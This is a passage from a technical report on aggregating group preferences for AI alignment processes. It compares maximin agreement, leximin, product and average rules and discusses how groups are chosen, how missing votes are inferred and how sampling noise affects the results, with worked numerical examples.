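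Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, trained a language model to predict how individuals would rate new items. They gave it either no information about the person or one of three things: the person's demographic traits, some of their earlier ratings, or a short description of their values that another model had inferred from those ratings. Demographic traits improved predictions a lot in a survey of American political opinions, where party was very informative, but very little in ratings of hate speech and toxicity. Earlier ratings improved predictions on all four large datasets.

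The team also sorted people into clusters according to which description of values best predicted their ratings. These clusters predicted new ratings better than the best demographic grouping of similar size. For toxicity and political opinions, two clusters kept more than half of the useful information about individuals. This supports the approach behind Polis, though not its algorithm. Only one dataset covered people's preferences between chatbot answers, and with about 8,000 ratings it was too small and noisy to settle much.

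*Why (not) use AI?* (2025) found that gender was strongly related to people's judgments of whether particular uses of AI should exist and whether they would use them. Race was mostly unrelated to these judgments, and so was political view for the personal uses where the study reports it. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) found that people who knew AI better and used it more were willing to let AI agents share more of their data. Grouping people by their experience with AI might therefore be more useful than some of the standard groupings, but the trials so far have not computed the lowest agreement rate across such groups.

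Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed how 1,500 people in 75 countries would instruct an AI model in their own words. Truthfulness came up in 49% of the answers, and most other values in fewer than a quarter. People openly disagreed about how human an AI should seem and how strict its guardrails should be. It would be natural to group participants by their views on these two questions, neither of which appears on a demographic form. The participants were English-speaking crowdworkers who wrote about 40 words each, so their answers show what comes to mind first rather than what people would accept after reflection.

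Dividing people by country in a global process has the same weakness. *Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries* (Ibrahim, Omari and Kaufman, 2026) found that between 58% and 88% of the variation in political attitudes lies within countries. Demographic traits were only weakly associated with attitudes, and the direction of the association varied by country. A left–right axis would not solve the problem either. Of the 81 countries with complete data, 39 were most divided over something that no left–right scale captures. The study's questions were about politics rather than AI, so this evidence is indirect.

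If segments only weakly predict people's views, so that dissenters are spread evenly across them, each segment's approval rate is close to overall support. Maximin agreement then selects nearly the same statements as a simple count of approvals. The 2023 policy trial is consistent with this: in all three runs, the lowest support in any segment was only five or six points below overall support. Such a small gap could mean that the guidelines bridged deep divides, or that there were no deep divides between the segments to begin with.

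Segments can still be useful, because maximin agreement compares the agreement rates of whole groups, and a trait that does little to predict an individual's view can still separate those rates by several points. Support for the vaccine guidelines was 15 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans. A clear majority of both parties was in favour, so knowing someone's party would not have changed the best guess about their vote, but a 15-point gap is more than enough to reorder a list of statements. Party is therefore worth including for contested political topics. Clusters look like the better choice for questions such as how warm or humanlike an AI should be.

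### What a rule loses if it does not know the groups

Computer scientists have studied how much worse the result could be if an organiser decided that the right groups are unknowable and that ignoring them is safer. Amanatidis, Anshelevich and colleagues (2026), in *Metric distortion under group-fair objectives*, represent people and options as points in a space, where the distance between a person and an option measures how badly the option suits that person. They judge each option by the average distance in whichever group is worst off, so the best option is the one a maximin rule would choose. The distortion of a voting rule is the largest possible ratio of the worst-off group's average distance under the option the rule picks to the worst-off group's average distance under the best option.

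Suppose 110 people are on a line, with 10 at position 0, 90 at position 2 and 10 at position 4. The options are at 1 and 3. These are mirror images, so a rule that uses everyone's position but not the groups has no basis for preferring either. If it picks the option at 1 and the ten people at 4 turn out to be a group, their average distance from that option is 3. The others might form ten groups, each with one person from 0 and nine from 2. The option at 3 would then have left the worst-off group with an average distance of 1.2, so the rule's choice made the worst-off group's average distance 2.5 times as large as it needed to be. With more people, the ratio approaches 3.

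If the rule picks the option with the smallest total distance to everyone, the worst-off group's average distance is at most 3 times the lowest achievable. Let w be the option the rule picks, and let o be the best option for the worst-off group. At least one group must be at least as close to w as to o on average, or o would have the smaller total. By the triangle inequality, the distance between w and o is then at most twice that group's average distance to o, and so at most twice the worst-off group's average distance under o. Replacing o with w adds at most the distance between them to any group's average, so the worst-off group's average distance can at most triple.

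If the rule uses only people's rankings of the options, the best guarantee weakens from 3 to 5. Larger groups improve the guarantee: for the rule that minimises total distance, the bound is 3 − 2μ/n, where μ is now the size of the smallest group and n is the number of people. This bound is 2 for two equal groups and 2.8 for ten equal groups. Even when the groups are known, a rule that uses only rankings can be off by a factor of 3 when there are two options. For more than two options, the best possible guarantee is an open question.

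The factor of 3 does not carry over to agreement rates. In a space of distances, two options that both suit one person perfectly must be at the same point, so each other person is suited equally well by both. Votes on statements have no such constraint. Suppose a group makes up 1% of the participants. All of its members reject statement X, which everyone else accepts, while 2% of every group reject statement Y. A rule that ignores groups picks X, because only 1% of people reject it overall. The rejection rate in the worst-off group is then 100%, which is 50 times the 2% it would have been with Y. With a smaller group, the ratio could be even larger. Ignoring groups therefore has its own risks, mainly for small groups.

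### Who should draw the groups, and on what grounds

Four grounds for recognising a group are most common, and they favour different people. One is a history of disadvantage, which favours groups that have done badly under majority voting and lets the organisers fix the list of groups in advance. Its drawbacks are also smaller than critics might expect. A large group whose members vote like everyone else rarely has the lowest agreement rate, so including it hardly changes the ranking. If its members do vote differently, that is a good reason to include it.

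An organiser can also choose groups by their stake in the outcome. Patients have more at stake than most people in a rule about medical advice, and former prisoners in a rule about legal advice, as the Collective Intelligence Project's work with them showed. But stakes change from one statement to the next. If the organiser used different groups for different statements, a statement that affects many groups would tend to score lower simply because its score would be the minimum across more groups. The organiser could avoid this by using the same groups for every statement on a topic and ranking statements only within that topic.

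Size is the most convenient basis for choosing groups, since large groups give reliable figures. But in a sample of 1,000, a minimum of 100 people per group means that any group making up less than a tenth of the population isn't counted separately, and these are often the groups that a majority can most easily ignore. Without a minimum, figures for small groups can be unreliable. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes a consultation on AI regulation in Taiwan in which 104 people voted online and Polis reported five opinion groups. That is about 21 people per group, so one person could move a group's agreement rate by roughly five points, and chance alone could decide which group came last. Recruiting extra members of small groups would be better. Maximin agreement ignores group size, so the extra members make a group's figure more accurate without giving the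 group more weight.

The remaining ground for choosing groups is observed disagreement, which clustering and the Community Notes model both use. It fits the purpose of bridging best, but using it means treating any people who vote together as a group, whatever their reasons. If a tenth of participants oppose every statement about treating people equally, an algorithm may well place them in a cluster, and the rule would then let them block those statements. An organiser who relies entirely on the algorithm would give them this power without considering whether such a group has a moral claim to it, or whether only individuals have claims.

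People also belong to several groups at once. The maximin formula allows groups to overlap, but overlapping groups can hide low agreement in the subgroups where they intersect. Suppose the young left, young right, old left and old right are equal in size, and 90% of the young left and the old right agree with a statement, but only 30% of the young right and the old left do. Agreement is then 60% among the young, the old, the left and the right, so the statement ties with U even though most people in two of the four subgroups don't agree with it.

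Researchers in machine learning call this kind of pattern fairness gerrymandering. A system can make equally few mistakes for men and women, and for Black and white people, but many more for Black women. One remedy is to test very many subgroups and weight each problem by the subgroup's size. Maximin agreement has no such weight, so testing every combination would push it towards unanimity. Five traits with three categories each produce 15 overlapping segments but 243 combinations, and a sample of 1,000 would have only about four people in each combination. So organisers have to pick the few combinations they have reason to worry about.

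An organiser can deliberately change the result by choosing the groups after the vote. They can block a statement by searching the results for a segment that rejects it and counting that segment as a group, or help it pass by merging that segment with a more supportive one. Participants may also try to create or join a group to gain a veto. The obvious safeguard is to publish the groups before the vote, ideally after consulting the people who will be in them. Konya and colleagues themselves chose the three sides in the peacebuilder dialogues, but representatives of each side reviewed the questions, the draft statements and the results.

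Gelauff recommends that organisers run their own cluster analysis after voting closes, because the clusters on the screen at that moment may not be the best summary of the votes. This is sensible, but it conflicts with fixing the groups in advance and lets an organiser try several clusterings and keep the most convenient one. A reasonable compromise is to commit to one grouping for the official ranking, then publish the votes and the rankings under several other groupings. In the example, readers would see that U scores 60 under every grouping, while S falls from 70 to 50 when a grouping separates left from right.

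## Measuring the lowest agreement from incomplete votes

Even after an organiser has settled on a set of groups, the groups' true agreement rates are unknown, because hardly any participant votes on every statement. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (2022) reports tests on twelve Polis conversations in which each voter judged 20 comments, which was 65% of the comments in the smallest conversation and about 1% in the largest.

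The precision of a group's rate depends on how many of its members voted on the statement, which can be a small fraction of the group. In Anthropic's trial, the average statement that survived moderation received at most 139 votes. That is plenty for two opinion clusters, but twelve equal segments would have had fewer than twelve votes each. Some people also vote much more than others. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) warns that this can bias the tallies when participants may cast as many votes as they like. Maximin agreement stops groups that vote more from outvoting groups that vote less, but members who vote on more statements still have more influence on their own group's rates.

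### Pseudocounts

Polis calculates its scores from the votes people actually cast. To make rates based on few votes less extreme, it adds pseudocounts of 1 to the number of agreeing votes and 2 to the total number of votes. If only three members of a group have voted on a statement and all three agree, the raw rate is 100%, the same as for a statement that all 300 voters agreed with. The adjusted rates are 4/5, or 80%, for the first statement and 301/302, or 99.7%, for the second.

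Pseudocounts pull a group's agreement rate towards 50%, regardless of how often the group usually agrees. If one group has not yet seen a popular statement, its default rate of 50% will usually be the lowest of any group, so maximin agreement would rank the statement low until that group voted.

### Vote inference

Remesh instead predicts the missing votes from the votes of similar people. *Faster Peace via Inclusivity* (Bilich, Masood and colleagues, 2023) describes an early method, which gives every pair of participant and response a score that rises with the probability of agreement. The software fits a table of these scores to the known votes, with a limit on the table's complexity so that the scores follow a few shared patterns. If people who endorse responses A and B nearly always endorse C, someone who endorsed A and B gets a high score for C. *Elicitation Inference Optimization for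 Multi-Principal-Agent Alignment* (Konya, Qiu and colleagues) introduced a later model that also uses a language model's representation of the text, so it can predict votes on a response that few people have read.

Bilich and colleagues tested their method on about 110 crowdworkers. With 15 answers per person, it predicted 70–80% of held-back votes correctly and estimated the share of participants who agreed with a response to within about 1.5 percentage points (one standard deviation). This margin is for the participants as a whole and assumes that the model is right. Konya and colleagues later suggested that a constant number of votes per person would probably be enough, regardless of the number of statements.

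A much larger test gives less reason for confidence. *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (Lequeu, Hafid et al., 2026) compared several kinds of model on 14 consultations, hiding 15% of the votes to test the predictions. Models that predicted individual votes well were hardly better at preserving approval rates, and the most accurate one ranked only sixth at preserving groups' approval rates. In the three consultations with demographic data, the error for the group whose rate was furthest off on each statement averaged about 22 percentage points, even with the best model.

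Some of the error is probably noise in the test itself. Two of the three consultations had only about six votes per statement, so the hidden 15% gave a very rough estimate of any group's true rate. Yes-or-no predictions could also have added to the error. Suppose 21 of a group's 30 members agree with a statement, and the model can't predict which ones. Its best prediction for each person is "agree", which is right 70% of the time but puts the group's agreement at 100%. Averaging the predicted probabilities would have given 70%. Lequeu and colleagues tested yes-or-no predictions, and Konya and colleagues also used them to fill in missing votes when selecting statements in the peacebuilder dialogues.

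Inference worked worst for people who had cast few votes, and its quality varied by language in a consultation held in 22 languages. Errors are a particular risk for a small group with unusual views, because the software has few similar voters to learn from. It may then fill in the group's missing votes with patterns from the majority, which could hide the objection that maximin agreement is supposed to detect.

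### Why the lowest observed rate is too low

Complete votes from a small sample would still leave a problem. Suppose there are 12 groups of 30 people, all of whom vote on a statement, and the true agreement rate behind each group is 80%. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in one group's rate, is:

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 30) = 0.073, or about 7 percentage points

Some groups' measured rates will be above 80% by chance, and others will be below. Maximin agreement uses the lowest, which is probably an underestimate. With 12 groups, the lowest measured rate is on average about 1.6 standard errors below the true rate of 80%, so the expected score is about 68%. The chance that every group's measured rate reaches 80% is about one in 400.

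This error can change the ranking because it varies between statements. It is largest for statements that all groups support about equally, because any group can then come last by chance. Suppose the statement above, V, is compared with a statement W that has true support of 90% in eleven groups and 72% in the twelfth. The twelfth group will usually come last, so W's expected score is about 71%, close to its true minimum. W therefore outscores V on average, although V's true minimum is eight points higher.

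The same effect applies to the 2023 policy trial. Konya and colleagues compared 19 segments in each final vote, the smallest with about 100 people. Even if every segment had equal support, chance would have put the lowest measured support about five points below the overall level. The observed gaps were five or six points, about what chance would produce. The 15-point difference between Democrats and Republicans on vaccines is too large for this effect to explain.

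### Why the winner's score falls in a new vote

Choosing the best of many statements introduces the opposite error. Suppose a process has 300 statements, all exactly like V, and chance affects each one separately. Their observed minimums average about 68%, but the highest will be about 78% because it was the luckiest. If the organiser repeats the vote with new people, the winner's expected score is 68% again. This ten-point drop doesn't reflect any change in opinion.

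In this example, the two errors nearly cancel, so the winner's 78% is close to the true 80%. They would not cancel with only two groups of 30, because the highest observed minimum would be above 90% and a new vote would bring it down to about 76%. A published score can therefore be too high or too low, depending on how many groups and statements the organiser compared.

### Remedies and what they cost

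A minimum group size disadvantages small groups. If one is used, it should be based on the number of votes a group cast on a statement rather than its number of members. Otherwise, a large group that rarely voted could still decide the result.

Shrinkage keeps small groups but moves their rates towards the overall rate:

shrunken rate = w × group's rate + (1 − w) × overall rate

The weight w, between 0 and 1, should be smaller for groups with fewer votes. Pseudocounts are a mild form of shrinkage towards 50%. The drawback of shrinking towards the overall rate is that a small group's real objection is hard to distinguish from chance variation in its votes. When w is one half, V's expected score rises to 74%, but W's rises to 80%, eight points above its true minimum.

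Oversampling, or recruiting more people from small groups than their share of the population, deals with the noise directly. Halving the standard error takes four times as many people, so the example would need 1,440 participants instead of 360. Expected scores under these options are as follows:

| Statement | True lowest rate | 30 people per group | 30 per group, shrunk by half | 120 per group |
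|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 80 | 68 | 74 | 74 |
| W | 72 | 71 | 80 | 72 |

Only the larger sample puts V ahead. It is also the most expensive option, particularly for groups that are rare on recruitment platforms.

An organiser who mainly wants to avoid accepting a statement by mistake can rank by a lower confidence bound, a cautious estimate that the true rate probably exceeds. The Wilson formula, which Lequeu and colleagues used to check approval rates, gives a 95% interval that starts at 63% for 24 agreeing votes out of 30, and at 75% for 240 out of 300. The lowest bound across the groups is a safe estimate of the lowest true rate, because it can be too high only if the bound for the group that truly agrees least is too high. But among hundreds of statements, some will have bounds that are too high by luck, and those are more likely to win. Ranking by these bounds also makes it harder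 for a statement to win if few people in some group have seen it. Lower bounds therefore accept fewer bad statements than shrinkage does but reject more good ones.

A statement may win partly by luck, and a final vote with new participants removes that luck from its score. The list is short by then, so everyone can vote on every statement and no votes have to be inferred. The 2023 policy trial did this with about 1,000 new people per topic. In the peacebuilder dialogues, the same participants voted on the final statements, which removed errors from inference but not any luck in who had taken part.

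A new vote takes time and money, and it can't bring back a statement that an earlier round wrongly eliminated. It also doesn't correct the downward error in the minimum or a bias in recruitment. About 31% of the people in the 2023 final votes were more excited than concerned about AI, compared with 10% in a national survey. Konya and colleagues found that people who were more excited than concerned were much more likely to support the policies, so the reported support may be too high in every segment.

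### Deciding whose preferences to collect

Organisers can also get more from a limited budget by choosing carefully whom to ask. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) presents a method for choosing them when language models predict most preferences and people supply the rest. Its data are choices between two chatbot answers rather than votes on statements, but the problem is similar.

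The method gives each person i a score Uᵢ for how accurately the training data represent that person's choices. Uᵢ is 1 minus the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, and a choice that the person has actually reported has no error. The method then aims to maximise:

J = Σ wᵢ × (Uᵢ + ε)^ρ / ρ

Here wᵢ is the person's weight, which can be higher for members of a chosen group, and ε is a small constant. If ρ is 1, only the weighted average of the scores matters. Lower values of ρ put more emphasis on people with low scores, and a sufficiently negative ρ leads to the allocation with the highest possible minimum, if there is only one such allocation. Since the true choices are unknown in advance, three other language models estimate where the predictions are wrong. The algorithm then repeatedly requests the answer with the largest estimated gain in J.

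In the main tests, the algorithm could request 20% of the answers, gave double weight to a target group, and set ρ to −5. The average score for the worst-represented tenth of people rose from about 78% to 87%, compared with 82% for the same number of random requests. The target group reached about 94%, compared with 85% for random requests. Models trained on the resulting data achieved 75–86% of the average improvement that a full set of real answers would have brought.

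Most of the benefit seems to have come from identifying which predictions were wrong rather than from the emphasis on fairness. With equal weights, lowering ρ from 1 to −5 raised the score of the worst-represented tenth by at most 0.3 points. After training, four different settings of the weights and ρ gave almost the same results. The "people" in these tests were fictional characters with synthetic preferences, and the target group was a random tenth of them. Members of a real minority may share views that all the language models misjudge in the same way, and then the algorithm would not detect that it needed to ask them.

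For votes on statements, the natural equivalent is to collect extra votes from any group that could plausibly have the lowest agreement rate. In 2023, Konya and colleagues proposed a simpler method: choosing the statements each person sees partly by how uncertain the software's estimates of the votes are.

### Simulated voters

Language models can also predict votes on statements. In the simplest version, a model reads which statements someone supported and opposed, then predicts that person's vote on another. Lequeu and colleagues tested this with a fairly small model, Qwen3-8B, on three consultations. No method, including this one, was clearly best overall. Their largest consultation would have required 250 million predictions, so they left it out of this test.

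*AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* cites an earlier study in which such predictions were well calibrated: when the model gave a 70% probability of agreement, people agreed about 70% of the time. But predictions can be well calibrated across all voters and still have large errors in a small group, and the paper notes that language models can represent minority opinions poorly. This weakness would especially affect a rule that depends on the group that agrees least.

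Inventing whole participants is riskier than filling gaps in a real person's votes. Adding a thousand simulated members to a small group would make the group's standard error look tiny, but if the model overestimates the group's support by 15 points, their votes will repeat that error. People may also feel disenfranchised if a machine votes for them. It is safer to use simulated votes to decide which statements to put to real people, and to count only real votes in the final score.

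### What an "agree" vote leaves out

Even complete and accurate agreement rates show little about how strongly people feel. In the final vote of the peacebuilder dialogues, participants answered on a five-point scale, but Konya and colleagues counted "agree" and "strongly agree" alike. To test its methods on votes without gaps, *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) reduced a seven-point scale to yes or no. "Somewhat agree" became a yes and "neutral" a no, so a group of indifferent people would look the same as a group of opponents.

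How important people consider a demand is also separate from how widely they agree with it. When the peacebuilders ranked their demands to world leaders, a demand received one point for first place, half a point for second, a third of a point for third and so on. The ceasefire demand averaged 0.88 points and no other demand averaged more than 0.33, although the lowest agreement rates across groups for all five demands were within four percentage points of each other.

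A "pass" on Polis is harder to interpret, because it can mean that someone is unsure, doesn't care or doesn't understand the statement. A group in which 60 members agree, 10 disagree and 30 pass has an agreement rate of 60% if passes count as votes and 86% if they don't. If passes count, a group unfamiliar with a topic could have the lowest rate without objecting to anything. Lequeu and colleagues discarded neutral votes, partly because Remesh does not offer them, so their benchmark doesn't show how well the models would predict a pass. Organisers who allow passes can publish each group's disagreement rate next to its agreement rate, so readers can tell a group that objects from one that has no view.

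## Minimum, product and average compared

After estimating how often each group agrees with each statement, an organiser needs a formula to combine the groups' rates into one score per statement. Economists call such a formula a social welfare function. Three examples are the minimum, the product and the average of the groups' rates.

### One family of rules

All three rules belong to a family called power means. If a statement has agreement rates a₁, …, aₘ in m groups, its score is:

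W_p = ((1/m) × (a₁^p + … + aₘ^p))^(1/p)

The organiser chooses p. When p is 1, W_p is the ordinary average, which equals overall support if the groups are the same size. As p approaches 0, W_p approaches the geometric mean, which is the m-th root of the product and so ranks statements in the same order. As p approaches minus infinity, W_p approaches the minimum.

The value of p determines how much more a gain counts in a group with low agreement. Under the average, a one-point rise in a group at 35% counts the same as a one-point rise in a group at 95%. Under the product, the rise in the lower group counts about 2.7 times as much, because 95/35 is about 2.7. When p is −5, it counts about 400 times as much. Under the minimum, the rise in the higher group does not count.

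Papers use different parameters for this family, so a setting is easy to misread. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, write the exponent as 1 − α and call α the degree of inequality aversion. An α of 0 gives the average, 1 gives the product and infinity gives the minimum. A parameter of 1 therefore means the product in their notation, but the average when the parameter is the exponent itself.

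### A worked example

Suppose that three groups of equal size vote on three statements:

| Statement | Group 1 (%) | Group 2 (%) | Group 3 (%) | Average (%) | Product | Minimum (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 95 | 95 | 35 | 75 | 0.316 | 35 |
| Q | 75 | 75 | 60 | 70 | 0.338 | 60 |
| R | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 | 0.238 | 62 |

The average selects P, the product selects Q and the minimum selects R. R scores two points higher than Q in group 3 and 13 points lower in each of groups 1 and 2. With 100 people in each group, choosing R over Q would satisfy two more people in group 3 and 26 fewer in groups 1 and 2 combined.

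P has the highest power mean when p is above about 0.2, and Q has the highest from there down to about −33. R has the highest only at more extreme values, below about −33. Q would have the highest even at p = −5, the value Ding and colleagues used when deciding whose preferences to collect.

The same is true in another family of rules, which d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, call the generalised Gini family. These rules sort a statement's rates from lowest to highest and take a weighted average, giving each rate at least as much weight as any higher one. If the lowest rate gets half the weight and the other two share the rest, P scores 65, Q scores 67.5 and R scores 62. R wins only once the lowest rate gets about 87% of the weight. These weights may also be easier to explain to participants than an exponent.

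The product also has a weakness, because it ranks P above R even though 65% of group 3 do not agree with P and a majority of every group agrees with R. If nobody had proposed Q, the product would have selected P. Something similar could have happened in Anthropic's trial, where 95% agreement in one cluster and 77% in the other was enough to pass the cut-off of 0.723. A statement with 84% agreement in both clusters would have failed, because its product is only 0.71.

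An organiser who finds both R and P hard to defend could exclude every statement with less than 50% agreement in any group and rank the rest by their average, which would select Q. But a statement with 49% agreement in one group would be excluded no matter how popular it was in the others, so the choice of threshold would matter a great deal.

The average can also fail to distinguish a compromise from a victory for one side. In an example from Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, half the population values three options at 1, ½ and 0, and the other half values them at 0, ½ and 1. Every option averages ½, but the product and the minimum both select the middle one. Pooled pairwise comparisons can't identify it either. Halpern and colleagues explain that, in an idealised setting, the usual way of training on such comparisons ranks answers by a fourth rule, the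 Borda count, which is how often people prefer an answer to a randomly drawn alternative.

### Ties and leximin

Maximin agreement considers only the lowest rate. It ranks a statement with agreement rates of 60%, 60% and 60% equal to one with rates of 60%, 90% and 90%, although the second has much more agreement in two groups and no less in the other. The product has this problem only when a group's rate is zero, and the pseudocounts in Polis prevent rates of zero.

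Leximin fixes this fault by breaking ties. If two statements have the same lowest rate, it compares their second-lowest rates, then their third-lowest, and so on. It therefore ranks the statement at 60%, 90% and 90% first.

Exact ties are rare in large groups but common in small ones, since a group of 30 has only 31 possible rates. They can also arise when a group has the same low rate of agreement with every statement. Suppose a fourth group joins the example and 40% of its members agree with each statement. Q and R now both have a minimum of 40%, so plain maximin can't separate them, even though the fourth group has no preference between them. Leximin then compares the next-lowest rates, 60% and 62%, and selects R, as it did before the group joined.

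Small differences between minimums are often due to chance, but treating them as ties can produce a cycle. Suppose that A has rates of 60% and 90%, B has 61.5% and 80%, and C has 63% and 70%, and that the organiser ignores gaps of less than two points between minimums. A then beats B, and B beats C, because their higher rates are better, but C beats A because their minimums are three points apart. Rounding all the rates to the nearest five points before comparing them avoids the cycle, but a tiny difference can then matter if it falls on a rounding boundary.

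### The axioms behind leximin

Leximin is also the only rule that satisfies a short list of conditions, or axioms. The economist Peter Hammond proved this in 1976 for individuals. The result carries over to groups if each group counts as one individual, whatever its size. There are three axioms:

- Anonymity: if groups swap their rates for a statement, its place in the ranking does not change.
- Strong Pareto: if every group agrees with one statement at least as much as with another, and some group agrees with it more, it ranks higher.
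- Hammond equity: suppose two statements differ in only two groups, and the same group has the lower rate under both. The statement that this group likes better ranks at least as high, however little the group gains and however much the other group loses.

A hypothetical statement with rates of 61.5%, 61.5% and 61% shows why these axioms require R to rank above Q. Its rate for group 3 is one point higher than Q's, and its rates for the other two groups are 13.5 points lower than Q's but still above group 3's. By Hammond equity, applied once for each of the two higher groups, the hypothetical statement ranks at least as high as Q. R has a higher rate than the hypothetical statement in every group, so by strong Pareto R ranks above it, and therefore above Q. The argument holds even if nobody proposed the hypothetical statement, because the axioms cover every possible combination of rates.

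The same argument works whenever one statement has a higher minimum than another. The losing statement's higher rates can fall almost to its lowest rate in exchange for a tiny increase in the lowest, and the winning statement then improves on all of them. Anonymity covers cases in which different groups have the lowest rate under the two statements. If the lowest rates are equal, the argument leaves them unchanged and starts from the second-lowest. Sen derives leximin in a closely related way in *Welfare Inequalities and Rawlsian Axiomatics*.

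Bosmans and Ooghe (2013), in *A characterization of maximin*, give a set of axioms for plain maximin. They keep anonymity and Hammond equity but weaken strong Pareto, so that a statement is sure to rank higher only if every group agrees with it more. They add continuity, which means roughly that tiny changes in the rates can't suddenly reverse a ranking. Leximin violates continuity. It ranks a statement with agreement rates of 60%, 90% and 90% above one with 60%, 60% and 60%, but reverses the order if the first statement's lowest rate falls to 59.99%.

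Anyone who accepts anonymity and Hammond equity therefore has to give up either strong Pareto or continuity. Giving up continuity, as leximin does, seems the smaller loss for ranking statements. Leximin's ranking jumps only when the lowest scores are exactly tied, and plain maximin would need a tie-breaker there anyway. Leximin also needs no extra data.

Hammond equity is the controversial axiom, and it doesn't always reduce inequality. Adapting an example from Bosmans and Ooghe, suppose four groups have rates of 10%, 50%, 95% and 95% for one statement and 11%, 12%, 95% and 95% for another. Hammond equity ranks the second statement higher, although the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, rises from 0.30 for the first to 0.39 for the second. A defender of maximin can avoid this problem by limiting Hammond equity to cases in which one individual is worst off and all the others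 are equally well off. Bosmans and Ooghe show that it always reduces inequality in those cases and that the axioms still lead to maximin. The more basic objection remains that maximin accepts any loss to the other groups in exchange for even the smallest gain to the lowest group.

### What the rules assume about comparisons between groups

Amartya Sen, whose 1970 work opened up this field, asked which comparisons between people a rule needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* distinguishes three kinds. Level comparisons show whether one person is better off than another, unit comparisons show how one person's gain compares with another's loss, and zero comparisons show whether someone is above or below a fixed point. Maximin and leximin need comparable levels, while the average needs comparable units.

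If agreement rates are just counts of people, all of these comparisons make sense. A rate of 62% is higher than one of 60%, and 13 points means 13 people in every hundred. The difficulty arises when an organiser treats the rates as a measure of how well a statement suits each group, because some groups may say "agree" more readily than others. Suppose that people in group 3 are reluctant to agree with anything, so that its rates understate its real support. The effect on the choice between P, Q and R depends on the correction:

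| Correction to group 3's rates | Average selects | Product selects | Minimum selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | P | Q | R |
| Add 10 points to each | P | P | Q |
| Multiply each by 1.2 | P | Q | Q |

Adding a constant to one group's rates never changes the ranking by averages, and multiplying them by a constant never changes the ranking by products. Either change can alter the ranking by minimums, but that ranking stays the same when every group's rates are transformed in the same way and the order of the rates is preserved. For example, if every rate is replaced with its logarithm, R still ranks first by minimum, but first place by average moves from P to Q. Maximin agreement therefore depends heavily on whether groups use the word "agree" in the same way, and less on whether the step from 60% to 70% means as much as the step from 80% to 90%.

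The product also needs a zero point. Multiplying scores comes from the mathematician John Nash's solution to bargaining problems, which multiplies each party's gain over what it would have without a deal. Multiplying raw agreement rates sets the zero point at 0% agreement. If the organiser measured gains from 30% instead, R would rank above P, because P's gain in group 3 would be only five percentage points.

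d’Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, showed how much turns on these assumptions. Both of the rules they compare satisfy strong Pareto, anonymity and a condition called independence, under which the ranking of two options depends only on how people rate those two. If only gains and losses are comparable between people, the sum of utilities is the sole rule that meets these conditions, and it ranks options in the same order as the average.

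For the case where only levels are comparable, d'Aspremont and Gevers add the condition that people who are indifferent between all the options should not affect the ranking. The rule must then be either leximin or its mirror image, which always favours the best-off. A rule based only on levels cannot take into account the size of a gain or loss. It therefore has to treat all conflicts in which one person is worse off than the other under both options the same way, settling them all for the worse-off person or all for the better-off one. Ruling out the second possibility leaves leximin, without assuming Hammond equity.

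This elegant argument gives little support to maximin agreement. Organisers know that R gains two points in group 3 and loses 13 in each of the others. They can decide to ignore these amounts, but that is a moral choice about priority that the data do not require. d'Aspremont and Gevers themselves doubted that gathering information about levels alone would save much once comparisons between people were allowed.

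### Adding and duplicating groups

A fixed cut-off on the product becomes stricter as the number of groups rises. If 85% of each group agrees with a statement, its product is 0.72 with two groups, 0.44 with five and 0.20 with ten. With five groups, a statement with equal support in each would need about 94% agreement to reach Anthropic's cut-off of 0.723. This is awkward on Polis, where the number of groups can change during a conversation. A statement could drop below the cut-off because the software had identified a third group, even if nobody had changed their mind.

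Taking the m-th root of the product removes this problem, because the geometric mean is then 85% however many groups there are. It doesn't change the ranking as long as all the statements have the same number of groups. A cut-off on the minimum needs no such correction when support is equal across groups.

Suppose the organiser splits group 3 into two halves with the same views and gives all four groups equal weight. P's average falls from 75% to 65%, Q's falls from 70% to 67.5%, and R's stays at 62%. The average now selects Q instead of P because group 3's views count twice. The product and the geometric mean also count them twice, but Q still wins under both. The minimums do not change, which is an advantage when nobody is sure how many groups there should be. Weighting the average by group size would also solve the problem, but larger groups would then count for more.

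### How much support the minimum can cost

In the example, choosing R instead of P lowers average support from 75% to 62%, a relative loss of 17%. Choosing Q costs 7%. In 2011, Dimitris Bertsimas, Vivek Farias and Nikolaos Trichakis gave this kind of loss the name "price of fairness" and worked out how large it can be when somebody divides resources among n parties. If every party could obtain the same maximum benefit, max-min fairness loses at most this share of the highest possible total:

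1 − 4n/(n + 1)²

For three groups, the limit on this loss is 25%. Suppose option X gives groups 1 and 2 everything they want and group 3 nothing, while option Y gives group 3 everything and the other two nothing. If the decision-maker can mix the options, an equal mixture gives every group half of what it wants. The total is 1.5, compared with 2 under X alone, which is the full 25% loss.

The product, known in this literature as proportional fairness, has a lower limit. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2025) improves on the earlier figures for it, reducing the limit for two parties from 8.6% to 6.7%. The largest possible losses for some numbers of parties are:

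| Parties | Max-min fairness | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 7% |
| 4 | 36% | 25% |
| 9 | 64% | 44% |

These limits assume that any mixture of two possible outcomes is also possible. That is reasonable for money or bandwidth, but an organiser who has to pick one statement from a list can't mix two of them. A lottery between statements or a balanced set of principles would come closer to the assumption. Without mixtures, the rule can lose almost all of the total agreement. Suppose three groups agree with one statement at rates of 100%, 100% and 0%, with a second at 0%, 0% and 100%, and with a third at 1%, 1% and 1%. Maximising the minimum selects the third statement, whose rates sum to 3 percentage points, compared with 200 for the first.

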